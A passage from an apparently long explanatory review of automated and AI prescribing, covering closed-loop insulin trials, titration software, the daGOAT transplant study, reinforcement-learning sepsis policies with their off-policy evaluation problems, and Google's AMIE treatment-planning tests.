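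*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) is the cleanest test of the control program itself, because the comparison group also had a pump and a sensor, but without the automation. The automated group spent 11 percentage points more of the day in range, or about 2.6 hours, and slightly less time below 70 mg/dL. The second result matters because a cruder program could have lowered average glucose simply by giving everyone more insulin, but that would have caused more lows.

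Russell and colleagues used a comparator closer to ordinary practice, letting control patients keep their existing method of insulin delivery, which for 30% of them was a hybrid automated system. The bionic pancreas still improved time in range by 11 percentage points. The gain may be larger for people on injections. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* describes a six-month trial in which, among patients who started with an HbA1c above 8%, final HbA1c was 0.7 percentage points lower on automated delivery than on injections. Among patients who started at or below 8%, automation cut the time spent below 70 mg/dL by 4.8 percentage points, or more than an hour a day.

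Trials of several devices have found similar results. Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues (2025), in *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems*, collected 37 randomised trials of seven systems in type 1 diabetes. They cite an earlier pooled estimate of about 11 percentage points more time in range than with other insulin treatment, much the same as in the two trials above. Their own analysis pools only the patients who used automation, without the control groups, so it can't properly rank the devices. The MiniMed 780G had the highest average time in range among adults and the lowest among children, which probably reflects who joined each trial more than the quality of its program.

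The main evidence for type 2 diabetes is *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, 2025), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The trial assigned 319 adults who already took insulin to either an updated Control-IQ system or their existing method, and gave both groups glucose sensors. After 13 weeks, average HbA1c had fallen from 8.2% to 7.3% with automation and from 8.1% to 7.7% without it. Patients with the worst control improved most. Healio's *Automated insulin delivery provides range of glycemic benefits in type 2 diabetes* (2025) reports that average HbA1c fell from 10.3% to 7.9% with automation among those who began at 9% or above. The pump's maker, Tandem, paid for the trial, and the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the system for adults with type 2 diabetes based on its results.

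Cambridge researchers have also tried removing the mealtime entries. In *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*, Daly, Boughton and colleagues (2023) had each patient spend eight weeks on full automation and eight on standard insulin therapy, in random order. Time in range was 66% on full automation and 32% on standard therapy. Part of that difference may come from the comparator. During standard therapy the patients wore a sensor whose readings they could not see, while patients in Kudva and colleagues' control group could watch their glucose and act on it.

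| Trial | People and length | Comparator | Time in range, automated v comparator | HbA1c difference, in percentage points | Severe lows, automated v comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, type 1 | 168, six months | Pump and sensor without automation | 71% v 59% | −0.33 | 0 v 0 |
| Russell and colleagues, type 1 | 326, 13 weeks | Usual method plus sensor | 65% v 54% | −0.5 | 10 v 3 |
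| Kudva and colleagues, type 2 | 319, 13 weeks | Usual method plus sensor | 64% v 52% | −0.6 | 1 v 0 |
| Daly and colleagues, type 2 | 26, two eight-week periods | Standard therapy, masked sensor | 66% v 32% | −1.4 | 0 v 0 |

All of these trials except Daly and colleagues' assigned about twice as many people to automation as to the control group, so raw counts of severe lows can exaggerate the difference. Russell and colleagues found 17.7 severe lows per 100 patient-years with the bionic pancreas (10 events) and 10.8 with standard care (3 events). Chance could easily produce this gap, but by a rough calculation the data are compatible with a rate on the device anywhere from half the control group's to nearly six times it. Although the trial showed better average glucose, it was much too small to show that severe lows were no more common with the device.

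In an earlier 12-week trial of the DBLG1 system, five severe lows occurred with automation and three without. *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems* attributes all of them to hardware faults or human error. Healio likewise reports that the single severe low in the 2025 trial did not come from a system error. This is reassuring about the dosing calculations, but a severe low harms the patient whatever its cause. A fair safety count therefore has to include failures of the pump, tubing and sensor, as well as mistakes by the wearer. Manufacturers have had to recall insulin devices over faults in several of these parts.

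Blocked or dislodged infusion sets were the most common problem. Clinicians recorded 214 episodes of high glucose in Russell and colleagues' bionic pancreas group, nearly all caused by infusion-set failure, and only 2 in the control group. The comparison is uneven because the protocol required staff to report such failures only for the bionic pancreas. Although the software chose every dose, patients could still call a clinic when something went wrong, and those using the bionic pancreas made 64 unscheduled visits, against 12 in the control group.

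None of these trials was designed to measure heart attacks, kidney failure or lost sight. In a commentary on the 2025 trial, Post, an internal medicine physician, notes that it did not include clinical outcomes. Doctors have good reason to accept HbA1c as a stand-in for these outcomes, because a large American trial in the 1980s and early 1990s showed that lowering it in type 1 diabetes protects the eyes, kidneys and nerves. The link is less simple for older people with type 2 diabetes, whom treatment can affect in other ways. In *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, Kitsios and Trakatelli (2026) note that patients on automation in the 2025 trial gained 2.4 kg on average even though their insulin dose fell, while the control group gained 0.9 kg.

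Kitsios and Trakatelli also mention that nobody has studied using one of these systems to start patients on insulin. Every patient in the trials had already been diagnosed and was already taking insulin. The trials therefore support delegating titration, but not the initial prescription.

*One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* followed 9,451 users outside trials, who kept the automation on for a median of 94% of the year. The analysis included only people with at least 12 months of continuous data, so it excludes anyone who stopped using the system sooner.

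### Titration between visits

Many people with type 2 diabetes have no pump and inject a long-acting insulin once a day. A clinician picks a starting dose, and the patient is then supposed to raise it every few days until their fasting glucose reaches a target. The rule can be as simple as adding two units every three days. In practice, the dose often isn't raised until the next appointment, and a patient can spend months on a dose known to be too low.

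Software can adjust insulin doses at home. In 2019 Bergenstal and colleagues published a randomised trial in the *Lancet* of a handheld device that recalculated doses from the patient's own glucose readings. All 181 patients also had support from clinicians. Over six months, HbA1c fell by 1.0 percentage point in the group with the device and by 0.3 percentage points in the group without it.

In 2023, Nayak and colleagues at Stanford tested a voice assistant for adjusting insulin doses. Each day it asked patients, through a smart speaker, about their insulin, their fasting glucose and any symptoms of low blood sugar, and then told them what dose to take. Only 32 people took part, half in a control group that received ordinary care. Patients with the assistant reached a suitable dose in a median of 15 days, while most of the control group had not reached one when the trial ended at eight weeks.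 Thirteen of the 16 patients with the assistant met their glucose target, compared with 4 of the 16 in the control group.

The difference is striking for such a small trial, but it's hard to say how much of it came from the dose calculation. Patients with the assistant took their insulin as instructed about 83% of the time, against 50% in the control group, and a daily reminder from a speaker might have achieved some of that improvement without calculating doses. The assistant also had less freedom than its conversational manner suggests, because a clinician had chosen the titration protocol for each patient, and the software collected the numbers and applied the protocol.

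Warfarin dosing is a much older and larger example. The drug prevents blood clots, but the right dose varies widely between people and changes with diet and other medicines. Too little allows clots and too much causes bleeding, so clinics regularly measure clotting time, as a ratio called the INR, and adjust the dose to keep it within a narrow range. Programs that suggest the next dose and test date have existed for decades.

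Poller and colleagues reported the major trial in 2008. They randomised more than 13,000 patients at 32 centres to dosing by one of two commercial programs or by experienced medical staff. Patients on computer-assisted dosing spent somewhat more time within their target range at most centres. They also had fewer bleeds, clots and other clinical events, but across the whole group the difference could have been due to chance. Among the 3,209 patients being treated for clots in the legs or lungs, those on computer-assisted dosing had 24% fewer events, though a subgroup result deserves less weight than one from the whole trial. Even so, software used as decision support under staff supervision had matched specialists at a dosing task, on outcomes that patients care about, well before language models were used in prescribing.

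Even with 13,000 patients and a drug notorious for causing harm, that trial did not settle whether the software reduced harm overall.

LIGHT, a randomised trial in China, tested software that advises doctors on treating high blood pressure. Doctors treated patients appropriately at about 78% of visits with the software and 62% without it. The difference in how many patients ended up with controlled blood pressure was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Better prescribing lowers blood pressure only if patients take the pills and doctors keep adjusting them.

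Heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs, is the best reason to want faster titration. Patients do better on several drugs at full dose, but many never reach those doses. In STRONG-HF, a trial published in 2022, clinicians raised the doses to full strength within two weeks of discharge from hospital. Within 180 days, 15% of these patients had died or returned to hospital with heart failure, compared with 23% under usual care. However, clinicians did all the titrating, and they repeatedly examined patients and checked their potassium and kidney function. The heart-failure agents that developers are now planning would have to arrange the same blood tests, because without them raising doses quickly could easily do more harm than raising them slowly.

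### daGOAT and the transplant ward

The closest thing to a trial of AI-issued prescriptions comes from a hospital ward in China. Chen, Cao and colleagues published it in *Nature Communications* in 2025. LaRocco and colleagues call it the only published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing they know of.

The patients had received blood-forming cells from donors who shared only half of their HLA, the tissue markers that the immune system uses to tell the body's own cells from foreign ones. These donors are usually close relatives and are easier to find than fully matched donors, but the mismatch raises the risk of acute graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's immune cells attack the patient's skin, gut and liver. Doctors grade the disease from I to IV, and the two highest grades are often fatal. They can give an immunosuppressant before the disease appears, but the drug raises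 the risk of infection and may weaken the donor cells' attack on any remaining cancer. Treating everyone gives many patients a drug they don't need, but if doctors wait for symptoms, treatment may come too late for some.

daGOAT was built to pick out the patients worth treating early. It grew out of a forecasting model that the same group published in 2022. The data behind that model include vital signs, fluid lost through diarrhoea and vomiting, blood counts, blood chemistry, counts of different immune cells and levels of inflammatory molecules, according to the Institute of Hematology and Blood Diseases Hospital's *Dynamic forecasting of severe acute graft-versus-host disease after transplantation* (2022). Many of these change from day to day, so the forecast can change too. By the time of the prescribing trial the system was following more than 140 such variables, write two of the investigators,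 Chen and Gale (2026), in *Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology*.

Before a forecast can lead to a prescription, somebody has to decide how high a patient's risk must be to justify the drug. However many variables go into the forecast, this cut-off involves a judgement about what matters to patients, because it depends on how bad it is to treat someone unnecessarily compared with failing to treat someone who needs the drug. Suppose, with invented numbers, that early treatment prevents half of severe cases, and that a severe case is ten times as bad as the drug's own harms. Treating a patient with risk *p* then does more good than harm when *p* × 0.5 × 10 is greater than 1, which means a risk above 20%. If the drug's harms were twice as bad, the cut-off would be 40%.

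Chen and Gale favour using software here because, they argue, doctors can't weigh so many variables at once. They cite an older study in which cancer specialists said they needed 15 facts about a patient before judging whether a transplant was appropriate. When researchers analysed the specialists' actual recommendations, three or four facts accounted for them. The specialists used fewer facts than they said they needed, but this doesn't show that their decisions were worse, since three or four facts may contain most of the useful information.

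*Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2025), a survey protocol from the same group, defines AI prescription as a process in which software evaluates the patient and writes the order, and a physician then considers whether it is safe, reasonable and economical. Under this definition, the order goes through unless the physician vetoes it, so how much the veto protects the patient depends on whether the physician actually reviews the order. The protocol describes daGOAT as an "autonomous" agent. Chen and Gale, writing a few months later, prefer to see AI as a co-pilot whose recommendations physicians must ratify.

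Checking the software's advice properly may be difficult. A physician can confirm that the dose is right and that the patient has no infection that would make the drug dangerous, but nobody can redo a forecast from 140 changing variables at the bedside. Chen and Gale concede that the more complex the decision, the more competent the physician has to be to evaluate the advice, and they conclude that only skilled physicians can safely use the most sophisticated models. If they are right, such systems will be hard to use safely where specialists are scarce.

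Chen and Gale report that most physicians and patients agreed to let the system prescribe, although they were free to modify or decline its orders. This is useful evidence that prescribing by default can work on a real ward with very sick patients, but weaker evidence that the orders were right. A doctor might accept an order because it matches their own judgement, because they trust colleagues who built the system, or because objecting takes effort.

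The investigators present daGOAT as a prospective proof of concept, not a randomised trial. It is therefore weaker evidence of benefit than the insulin trials, though it is much closer to what people mean by AI prescribing. Comparisons with earlier patients, or with patients treated elsewhere, can mislead because transplant care keeps improving and doctors may choose different patients for a trial.

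Even a randomised trial would need a carefully chosen comparator. If patients with daGOAT did better than patients under usual care, the drug itself might be the reason, and doctors could get the same result by giving it to anyone who looked unwell. To test the software's choice of patients, a trial would also need a group in which doctors decided without the software who received the same drug. Such a trial is feasible. If 20% of patients normally developed severe disease and the software halved that rate, about 200 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

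### From insulin pumps to language models

Insulin programs succeed under conditions that are rare in prescribing. The first is frequent measurement. A sensor that reads every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, or about 26,000 for each patient over a 13-week trial. The 200 or so people on automated dosing in Kudva and colleagues' trial gave the program more than five million chances to misjudge a dose. Each reading closely resembles the next, so these aren't independent tests, but they cover many meals, nights and bouts of exercise. If the same number of people renewed a 90-day supply of lisinopril through a language model, the model would make about 200 decisions in the same 13 weeks.

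An insulin program can also do very little beyond giving more or less of one drug, up to a cap, so engineers can work out in advance the worst dose it could deliver. A formulary and fixed rules limit a renewal agent's actions in a similar way, but they don't limit what patients say to it. When the woman on lisinopril mentions that she "stopped the water pill after the hospital", the agent has to work out which drug she means, who stopped it and whether that changes anything, a skill that no trial of a glucose controller tests.

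The treatments also differ in how quickly mistakes show up. If an insulin dose is slightly too high, the next few glucose readings fall and the program cuts back, so a patient can be safe with a controller that is often a little wrong. Prescription renewals lack this feedback, so the system has to be right the first time. Warfarin falls in between, with blood tests days or weeks apart, and the benefits of software were correspondingly harder to demonstrate.

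Engineers also know most of the ways an insulin system fails. Sensors lose their signal and tubes block, but the device can detect many such faults and fall back on a safe routine. One of the Cambridge trials, *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults*, shows both the value and the limits of this in patients on dialysis. The only severe episode of low blood sugar in the automated period happened while the loop wasn't running. A language model that overlooks a drug interaction gives no comparable signal, and its summary of the interview may read as smoothly as a correct one.

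daGOAT managed with slower feedback and a less obvious way of failing, but its patients were under close watch by transplant specialists who could veto every order. People who renew prescriptions online because they have no doctor are in nearly the opposite position.

Of these systems, the Stanford voice assistant most resembles a language-model prescriber from the patient's side, because it talked to people at home and told them what to take. However, it based its instructions on a daily glucose reading and a rule that a clinician had chosen, and only 16 patients used it.

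## Treatment policies learned from past patient records

Engineers and clinicians wrote the dosing rules for the insulin pumps and the Stanford voice assistant. Software can instead derive a treatment rule from hospital records of what doctors gave thousands of patients and which patients survived. This approach is most attractive where doctors disagree about the right treatment. The best-known example is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

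Antibiotics fight the infection. Meanwhile, doctors have to keep the patient's blood pressure high enough to supply the organs. They give intravenous fluids, which add volume to the circulation, and vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, and high doses of some vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Nobody knows how much of each a given patient needs, and practice varies widely.

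### How the AI Clinician learned its policy

Reinforcement learning is a way of finding the decisions that lead to the best total reward over time. A program learning a game does this by trial and error, but no hospital could let a program experiment like that on patients in intensive care. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, had their program learn from old records. They took about 17,000 admissions to intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital and built the system, called the AI Clinician, in five steps:

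1. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour blocks and described each block by 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering program sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients, called states.
2. They sorted doses of fluid into five levels and doses of vasopressor into five levels, which gives 25 possible combinations, or actions.
3. For each state and action, they counted how often patients moved on to each of the other states. They left out moves that occurred fewer than five times.
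4. They set a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with nothing in between.
5. The program then searched for the action with the highest value in each state.

The value of an action depends on where it tends to lead:

value of action = average over the next states of (reward on arrival + 0.99 × value of that state)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small dose of vasopressor leads to a state worth 60 in 80% of cases and to a state worth −20 in the other 20%. Its value is 0.99 × (48 − 4), or about 44. If more fluid leads to each of these states half the time, its value is about 20, so the program picks the vasopressor. Changing the choice in one state alters the values of the states before it, so the program repeats the calculation until nothing changes. The policy is the resulting list of one recommended action for each state.

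The AI Clinician's policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Its developers tested it on records of about 79,000 admissions to 128 other US hospitals, where patients had been on vasopressors 17% of the time, compared with 30% under the policy. They estimated the policy's value at 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors' decisions, and concluded that the policy's value was "on average reliably higher".

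An average reward of 84.5 on a scale from −100 to +100 implies that fewer than 8% of patients would die, whereas 16.4% actually died in hospital. The policy would thus have halved mortality just by changing the doses of familiar drugs, even though, by the developers' own account, attempts to find new treatments that reduce deaths from sepsis had failed for 10 to 15 years. That would be surprising enough to make the estimate suspect.

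### Judging a policy that nobody followed

A hospital could measure a policy's value by using it on many patients and counting the survivors. Estimating it from patients whose doctors were doing something else is called off-policy evaluation. The usual method, importance sampling, gives most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic estimate as:

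V̂ = (1/N) × Σₙ wₙRₙ

wₙ = Πₜ [π_e(aₜ | sₜ) ÷ π_b(aₜ | sₜ)]

Here N is the number of patients, Rₙ is the outcome for patient n, and wₙ is the weight of that patient's record. At each step t, the patient was in state sₜ and received action aₜ. π_e is the probability that the new policy would choose that action, and π_b is the probability that clinicians would. The weight is the product of the ratios π_e/π_b over all the steps.

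Suppose a policy recommends exactly one action at each of five steps, and clinicians chose that action 30% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that a record follows the policy throughout is 0.3⁵, or 0.00243, so about 24 of 10,000 records do. Each of these gets a weight of (1 ÷ 0.3)⁵, or about 412, and the rest get zero because they depart from the policy at least once. If five of the 24 patients died, the estimated mortality would be 21%, but the data would be compatible with a rate from about 7% to 42%. Over 13 steps, the average length of stay in Gottesman and colleagues' data, only about one record in six million would match.

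Researchers can make the estimate steadier with weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This keeps the estimate within the possible range but biases it. The AI Clinician's developers used this method. They also softened the policy so that it took its recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. No record then has a weight of exactly zero, but one mismatched step still typically shrinks a record's weight by a factor of hundreds, so the records that match almost perfectly dominate the result.

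Gottesman and colleagues counted how many patients contribute when a policy recommends only one action in each state. They learned a policy from the same Boston database, also with 750 states, and set aside 3,855 patients to test it. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero. Their records were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour blocks instead of 13. Even a policy of always doing what doctors most often did in each state matched only 167 patients.

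The policy was also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The new policies matched the original on only 26% of treatment choices, so a patient's recommended dose could depend on an arbitrary setting in the clustering program.

### Sicker patients receive more treatment

Having more records would help with the shortage of matches but not with confounding by indication. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die, so treatment can look harmful even when it helps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug cuts deaths by a fifth in both mild and severe cases:

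| Patients | Deaths among treated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 8 of 100 (8%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Severe | 360 of 900 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| All | 368 of 1,000 (37%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

In the bottom row, a drug that saves lives seems to more than double the risk of death. Comparing patients within each upper row removes this error, but only if the records show who was severely ill. A doctor may have acted on something nobody entered in the database, such as the colour of a patient's skin or a conversation with the surgeon. In that case, a larger database makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error.

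Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policy tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. There was hardly any evidence of what happened without aggressive treatment, so minimal treatment appeared better. The AI Clinician's developers tried to prevent this problem by excluding treatment choices that were rare in the records.

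They also presented a graph in which mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones and rose as the gap widened. But Gottesman and colleagues had already found much the same U shape for policies of random doses and of no treatment at all. Most recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest doses that doctors gave, so the gap mostly measured how much of the drug a patient had received, and the patients who received the most were the sickest. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, had co-authored that earlier critique.

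End-of-life care causes a similar problem. Doctors may stop vasopressors because the patient has recovered, or because the patient is dying and the family has chosen comfort care. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that intensive care databases have no label to distinguish the two. The AI Clinician's developers excluded patients who died within a day of the end of their data and whose vasopressors had stopped by then. That rule is sensible, but it relies on guessing the doctor's intention from when the patient died.

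### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) made the sharpest criticism, in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They found that in most of the developers' 500 versions of the model, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored better than the doctors' actual treatment. They argued that the scoring leaves out hard cases. When a patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors, but it has almost no weight in a policy's score if the policy would have treated that patient differently.

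Jeter and colleagues also built their own version, using 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. One patient's blood pressure stayed below the usual minimum for much of a 15-hour period while their program recommended nothing. They objected to the four-hour blocks as well. A patient's pressure can collapse and recover on a vasopressor within one block, and the average will then look like a normal pressure in a patient receiving the drug. A program could learn from such blocks to give vasopressors to people who don't need them.

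Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied to each criticism in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the no-treatment score was misleading, because it counts only patients who received neither drug, and these were the healthiest. But they denied that the same bias explained their own policy's score, since it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They rejected the single-patient example as cherry-picked and noted that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and a much narrower group of patients. They rewarded 90-day survival instead of blood pressure because treatments that improve short-term measurements have sometimes made survival worse.

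The developers are right that Jeter and colleagues did not reproduce their system, and one strange recommendation from a different model proves little. Their defence of the score is weaker. If a policy recommends more vasopressor, the patients whose treatment matches it cannot all be untreated, but they could still be unrepresentative in other ways. The developers also reported that in more than two-thirds of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action at least 5% of the time. This shows that the advice was rarely bizarre, but if doctors chose the recommended action 5% of the time at each step, they would match the policy for five steps in a row in only about one in three million records.

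As another check, they simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy and obtained a mortality of 22.47%, almost exactly the 22.5% in the data. But the model had learned from the results of those same doctors' decisions, so the agreement does not show that the model can predict what happens when treatment changes.

The developers and their critics disagreed less about whether the system was ready for use. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that it was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients and needed prospective testing. A relevant randomised trial, ARISE-FLUIDS, has since compared two treatments in 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, in which blood pressure stays low despite fluids. *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial*, on the medical blog St Emlyn's, explains that one group received early vasopressors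 and restricted fluids, while the other received more fluids and later vasopressors. *Landmark Australasian study finds no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors*, from the New Zealand research institute MRINZ, reports similar 90-day survival in both groups. Fluid on the lungs occurred in 0.6% of patients given early vasopressors and 5.0% of the other group.

The AI Clinician would have moved average care toward earlier vasopressors and less fluid. ARISE-FLUIDS suggests that this change is reasonable and may spare some patients a complication, but it does not support the very large survival gain estimated in 2018. A policy that picked the right patients for each treatment could still do better than either strategy applied to everyone, but the trial did not test this.

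### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually give norepinephrine as the first vasopressor in septic shock and can add another, vasopressin, if it is not enough. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), published in *JAMA* by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), used reinforcement learning to decide when to add vasopressin. It used better data than the AI Clinician study and replaced that system's 25 actions with a single choice each hour, whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival with blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a blood chemical that rises when tissues are short of oxygen.

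The researchers trained the program on 3,608 patients in California and tested its rule for starting vasopressin on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. Under the rule, 87% of the test patients would have received vasopressin, compared with the 31% who actually did. They would also have started it while on a lower dose of norepinephrine, with a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute compared with 0.37. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, Kalimouttou and colleagues found that the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

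Kalimouttou and colleagues checked carefully for confounding. For example, they tested whether matching the rule was associated with something it could not plausibly affect, such as whether a death fell in an odd or an even hour, and found no association. They also calculated an E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole result. It was 1.46, meaning that the factor would have to make both rule-matching care and death about 46% more likely. A hidden factor that strong is plausible in intensive care. The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors had dealt with it, and either might matter that much. The researchers themselves suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of an attentive team, which would be another such factor.

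The result also depended on choices in the analysis. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour blocks or weighted every part of the reward equally. When they gave later rewards somewhat less weight, the odds ratio changed to 0.91 (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.11). There is no medical basis for deciding which of these settings is correct, so a benefit that depends on them is fragile.

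Earlier trials of vasopressin had mixed results. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that adding vasopressin did not improve overall survival in a trial of 778 patients, although among the less severely ill, fewer of those given it had died after 90 days (35.8% against 46.1%). *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians reading AI studies, cites pooled trials in which the relative risk of death with vasopressin-type drugs was 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). It calls the OVISS benefit "above expectations" and advises caution. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* quotes the intensive care doctor Natalie Achamallah, who said the study did not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

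In 2026 *JAMA* published a randomised comparison of earlier and later vasopressin in 3,959 patients with septic shock at 13 US hospitals (Quotidiano Sanità, *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero*, 2026). Starting earlier did not reduce deaths or improve other outcomes (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, *Septischer Schock*, 2026).

The trial is very probably VASSPR. Its protocol, *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, compares starting vasopressin when the other vasopressors reach a dose equivalent to 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute with waiting until they reach 0.4. Whole hospitals used one threshold and later switched to the other, and doctors could depart from it for individual patients. If this is the same trial, its two strategies differed more than the OVISS rule and ordinary care did.

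If the odds ratio of 0.81 had been the true effect of starting earlier, a mortality of 40% would have fallen to about 35%. A trial of nearly 4,000 patients would usually detect a difference that large, although randomising hospitals instead of patients and letting doctors deviate from the protocol make detection harder.

Defenders of the learned rule can fairly object that nobody in the trial followed it. The rule also used lactate, organ function and the time since shock began, whereas VASSPR's thresholds depend only on the dose of other drugs. But the objection is weaker because the rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients. It therefore differed from ordinary care mostly by using the drug more often and sooner, which is close to what the trial tested.

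### How far the records can be trusted

Kalimouttou and colleagues said that bedside use would need randomised trials, and the vasopressin result supports that view. Analysing records can suggest which of many possible rules is worth testing in a trial, and the lower-dose start in OVISS was a reasonable candidate. It can't yet serve even as a safety check, because a method that sometimes ranks giving no treatment above the care sepsis patients actually received could also rate a dangerous policy as safe.

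Changing the kind of model does not solve this. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses a language model to propose treatments, but the policy still chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor every four hours, and the paper still estimates the results from past records. The paper adds data from 571 patients at a Beijing hospital, which helps to show whether the policy suits another hospital, but not whether those patients would have lived longer under it.

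Off-policy evaluation should work better for some other decisions. Gottesman and colleagues contrast sepsis, where the outcome is known only at the end, with glucose control, where each reading can count as a result. They recommend looking for small changes to what doctors already do, because the records then contain more patients whose treatment matches the proposed policy. Whether to renew the 61-year-old woman's lisinopril is a single yes-or-no decision, so almost any sensible rule would match a large share of past records. Confounding would still be a problem. Doctors who refused to renew lisinopril often had a reason, such as failing kidneys, and if the pharmacy record omitted that reason, the refusal would appear to cause the harm that followed.

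Randomisation removes this difficulty. A clinic that randomised patients between two acceptable doses could later use those records to evaluate other rules for choosing between them. The developers of daGOAT, the transplant system, built their model on past data and then tested it in a prospective study on a ward, but nobody appears to have run a randomised trial of the AI Clinician's policy or the OVISS rule. To show that records alone can justify putting a policy into use, researchers would have to publish their estimates before such trials began, and the trials would have to confirm them repeatedly.

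## Tests of language models on simulated patients and real case files

Hospital data record only what happened under the treatment each patient received, so they can't show how a patient would have done under a different one. Most tests of language models avoid this problem by not measuring outcomes. Researchers give the model an invented patient or an old case and ask doctors to grade its treatment plan. This is quick and puts nobody at risk, but the result depends heavily on who grades the plan and what they count as a good one.

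Many of the best-known results concern diagnosis. For instance, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that its system MAI-DxO solved 83% of very hard published cases, while physicians solved 36%. Treatment is harder to grade than diagnosis because two good doctors may treat the same patient differently, whereas a patient either has pneumonia or doesn't.

### AMIE over three visits

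AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is a research system from Google that began as a diagnostic chatbot. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, extended it to treatment over several visits. One part of the system chats with the patient and replies within seconds. Another takes up to a minute to write the treatment plan, using UK guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and from BMJ Best Practice, a reference service for clinicians. The library of 627 documents holds about five times as much text as the underlying Gemini model can read at once, so the planning part works in stages:

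1. It writes up to five search queries about the patient.
2. It compares them with the titles and summaries of the guidelines and retrieves the closest matches, about six documents on average.
3. It reads those documents in full, together with its notes from all the visits so far, and writes four draft plans. Each draft analyses the patient, sets goals, and then lists tests and treatments with a citation for each.
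4. It merges the drafts into one plan.

Reading whole documents helps when a patient has two diseases and the treatment for one affects the other. But if the search misses the kidney guideline, for example, the plan may leave out kidney problems and still look well sourced. The software can cite only documents it has retrieved, so it can't invent a source, though it may still misread one.

Palepu and colleagues tested AMIE on 100 invented cases, 20 in each of five areas of medicine. Trained actors played each patient through three text-chat visits with AMIE and three with one of 21 primary care physicians in Canada and India, who could search the same guidelines. Ten specialists then graded the plans without knowing who had written them. At the first visit they rated 88% of AMIE's plans as appropriate overall, compared with 74% of the physicians'. At later visits the difference was small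 enough to be due to chance. AMIE had a more consistent lead in the precision of its treatments and in how well they matched the guidelines:

| Share of cases with a favourable rating | Visit 1, AMIE v physicians | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments sufficiently precise | 94% v 67% | 90% v 70% | 91% v 70% |
| Treatments in line with guidelines | 89% v 75% | 91% v 76% | 93% v 81% |

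A precise plan gives the details a pharmacy needs, such as which antibiotic to dispense, at what dose and for how many days. However, the physicians typed their plans into a questionnaire, and some may have left out details that a real prescribing system would have required.

The second row of the table favours a system designed to look up guidelines over physicians who normally work in countries with different ones. Following a guideline is not always the best treatment, and Palepu and colleagues acknowledge that experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices do. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

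The results are good evidence that a language model can write treatment plans about as well as primary care physicians when the case is written out and the guidelines are available. They are less reassuring about autonomous prescribing, because 12% of AMIE's first-visit plans were not rated "appropriate" and, with autonomous prescribing, no clinician would have corrected them.

### Questions about drugs

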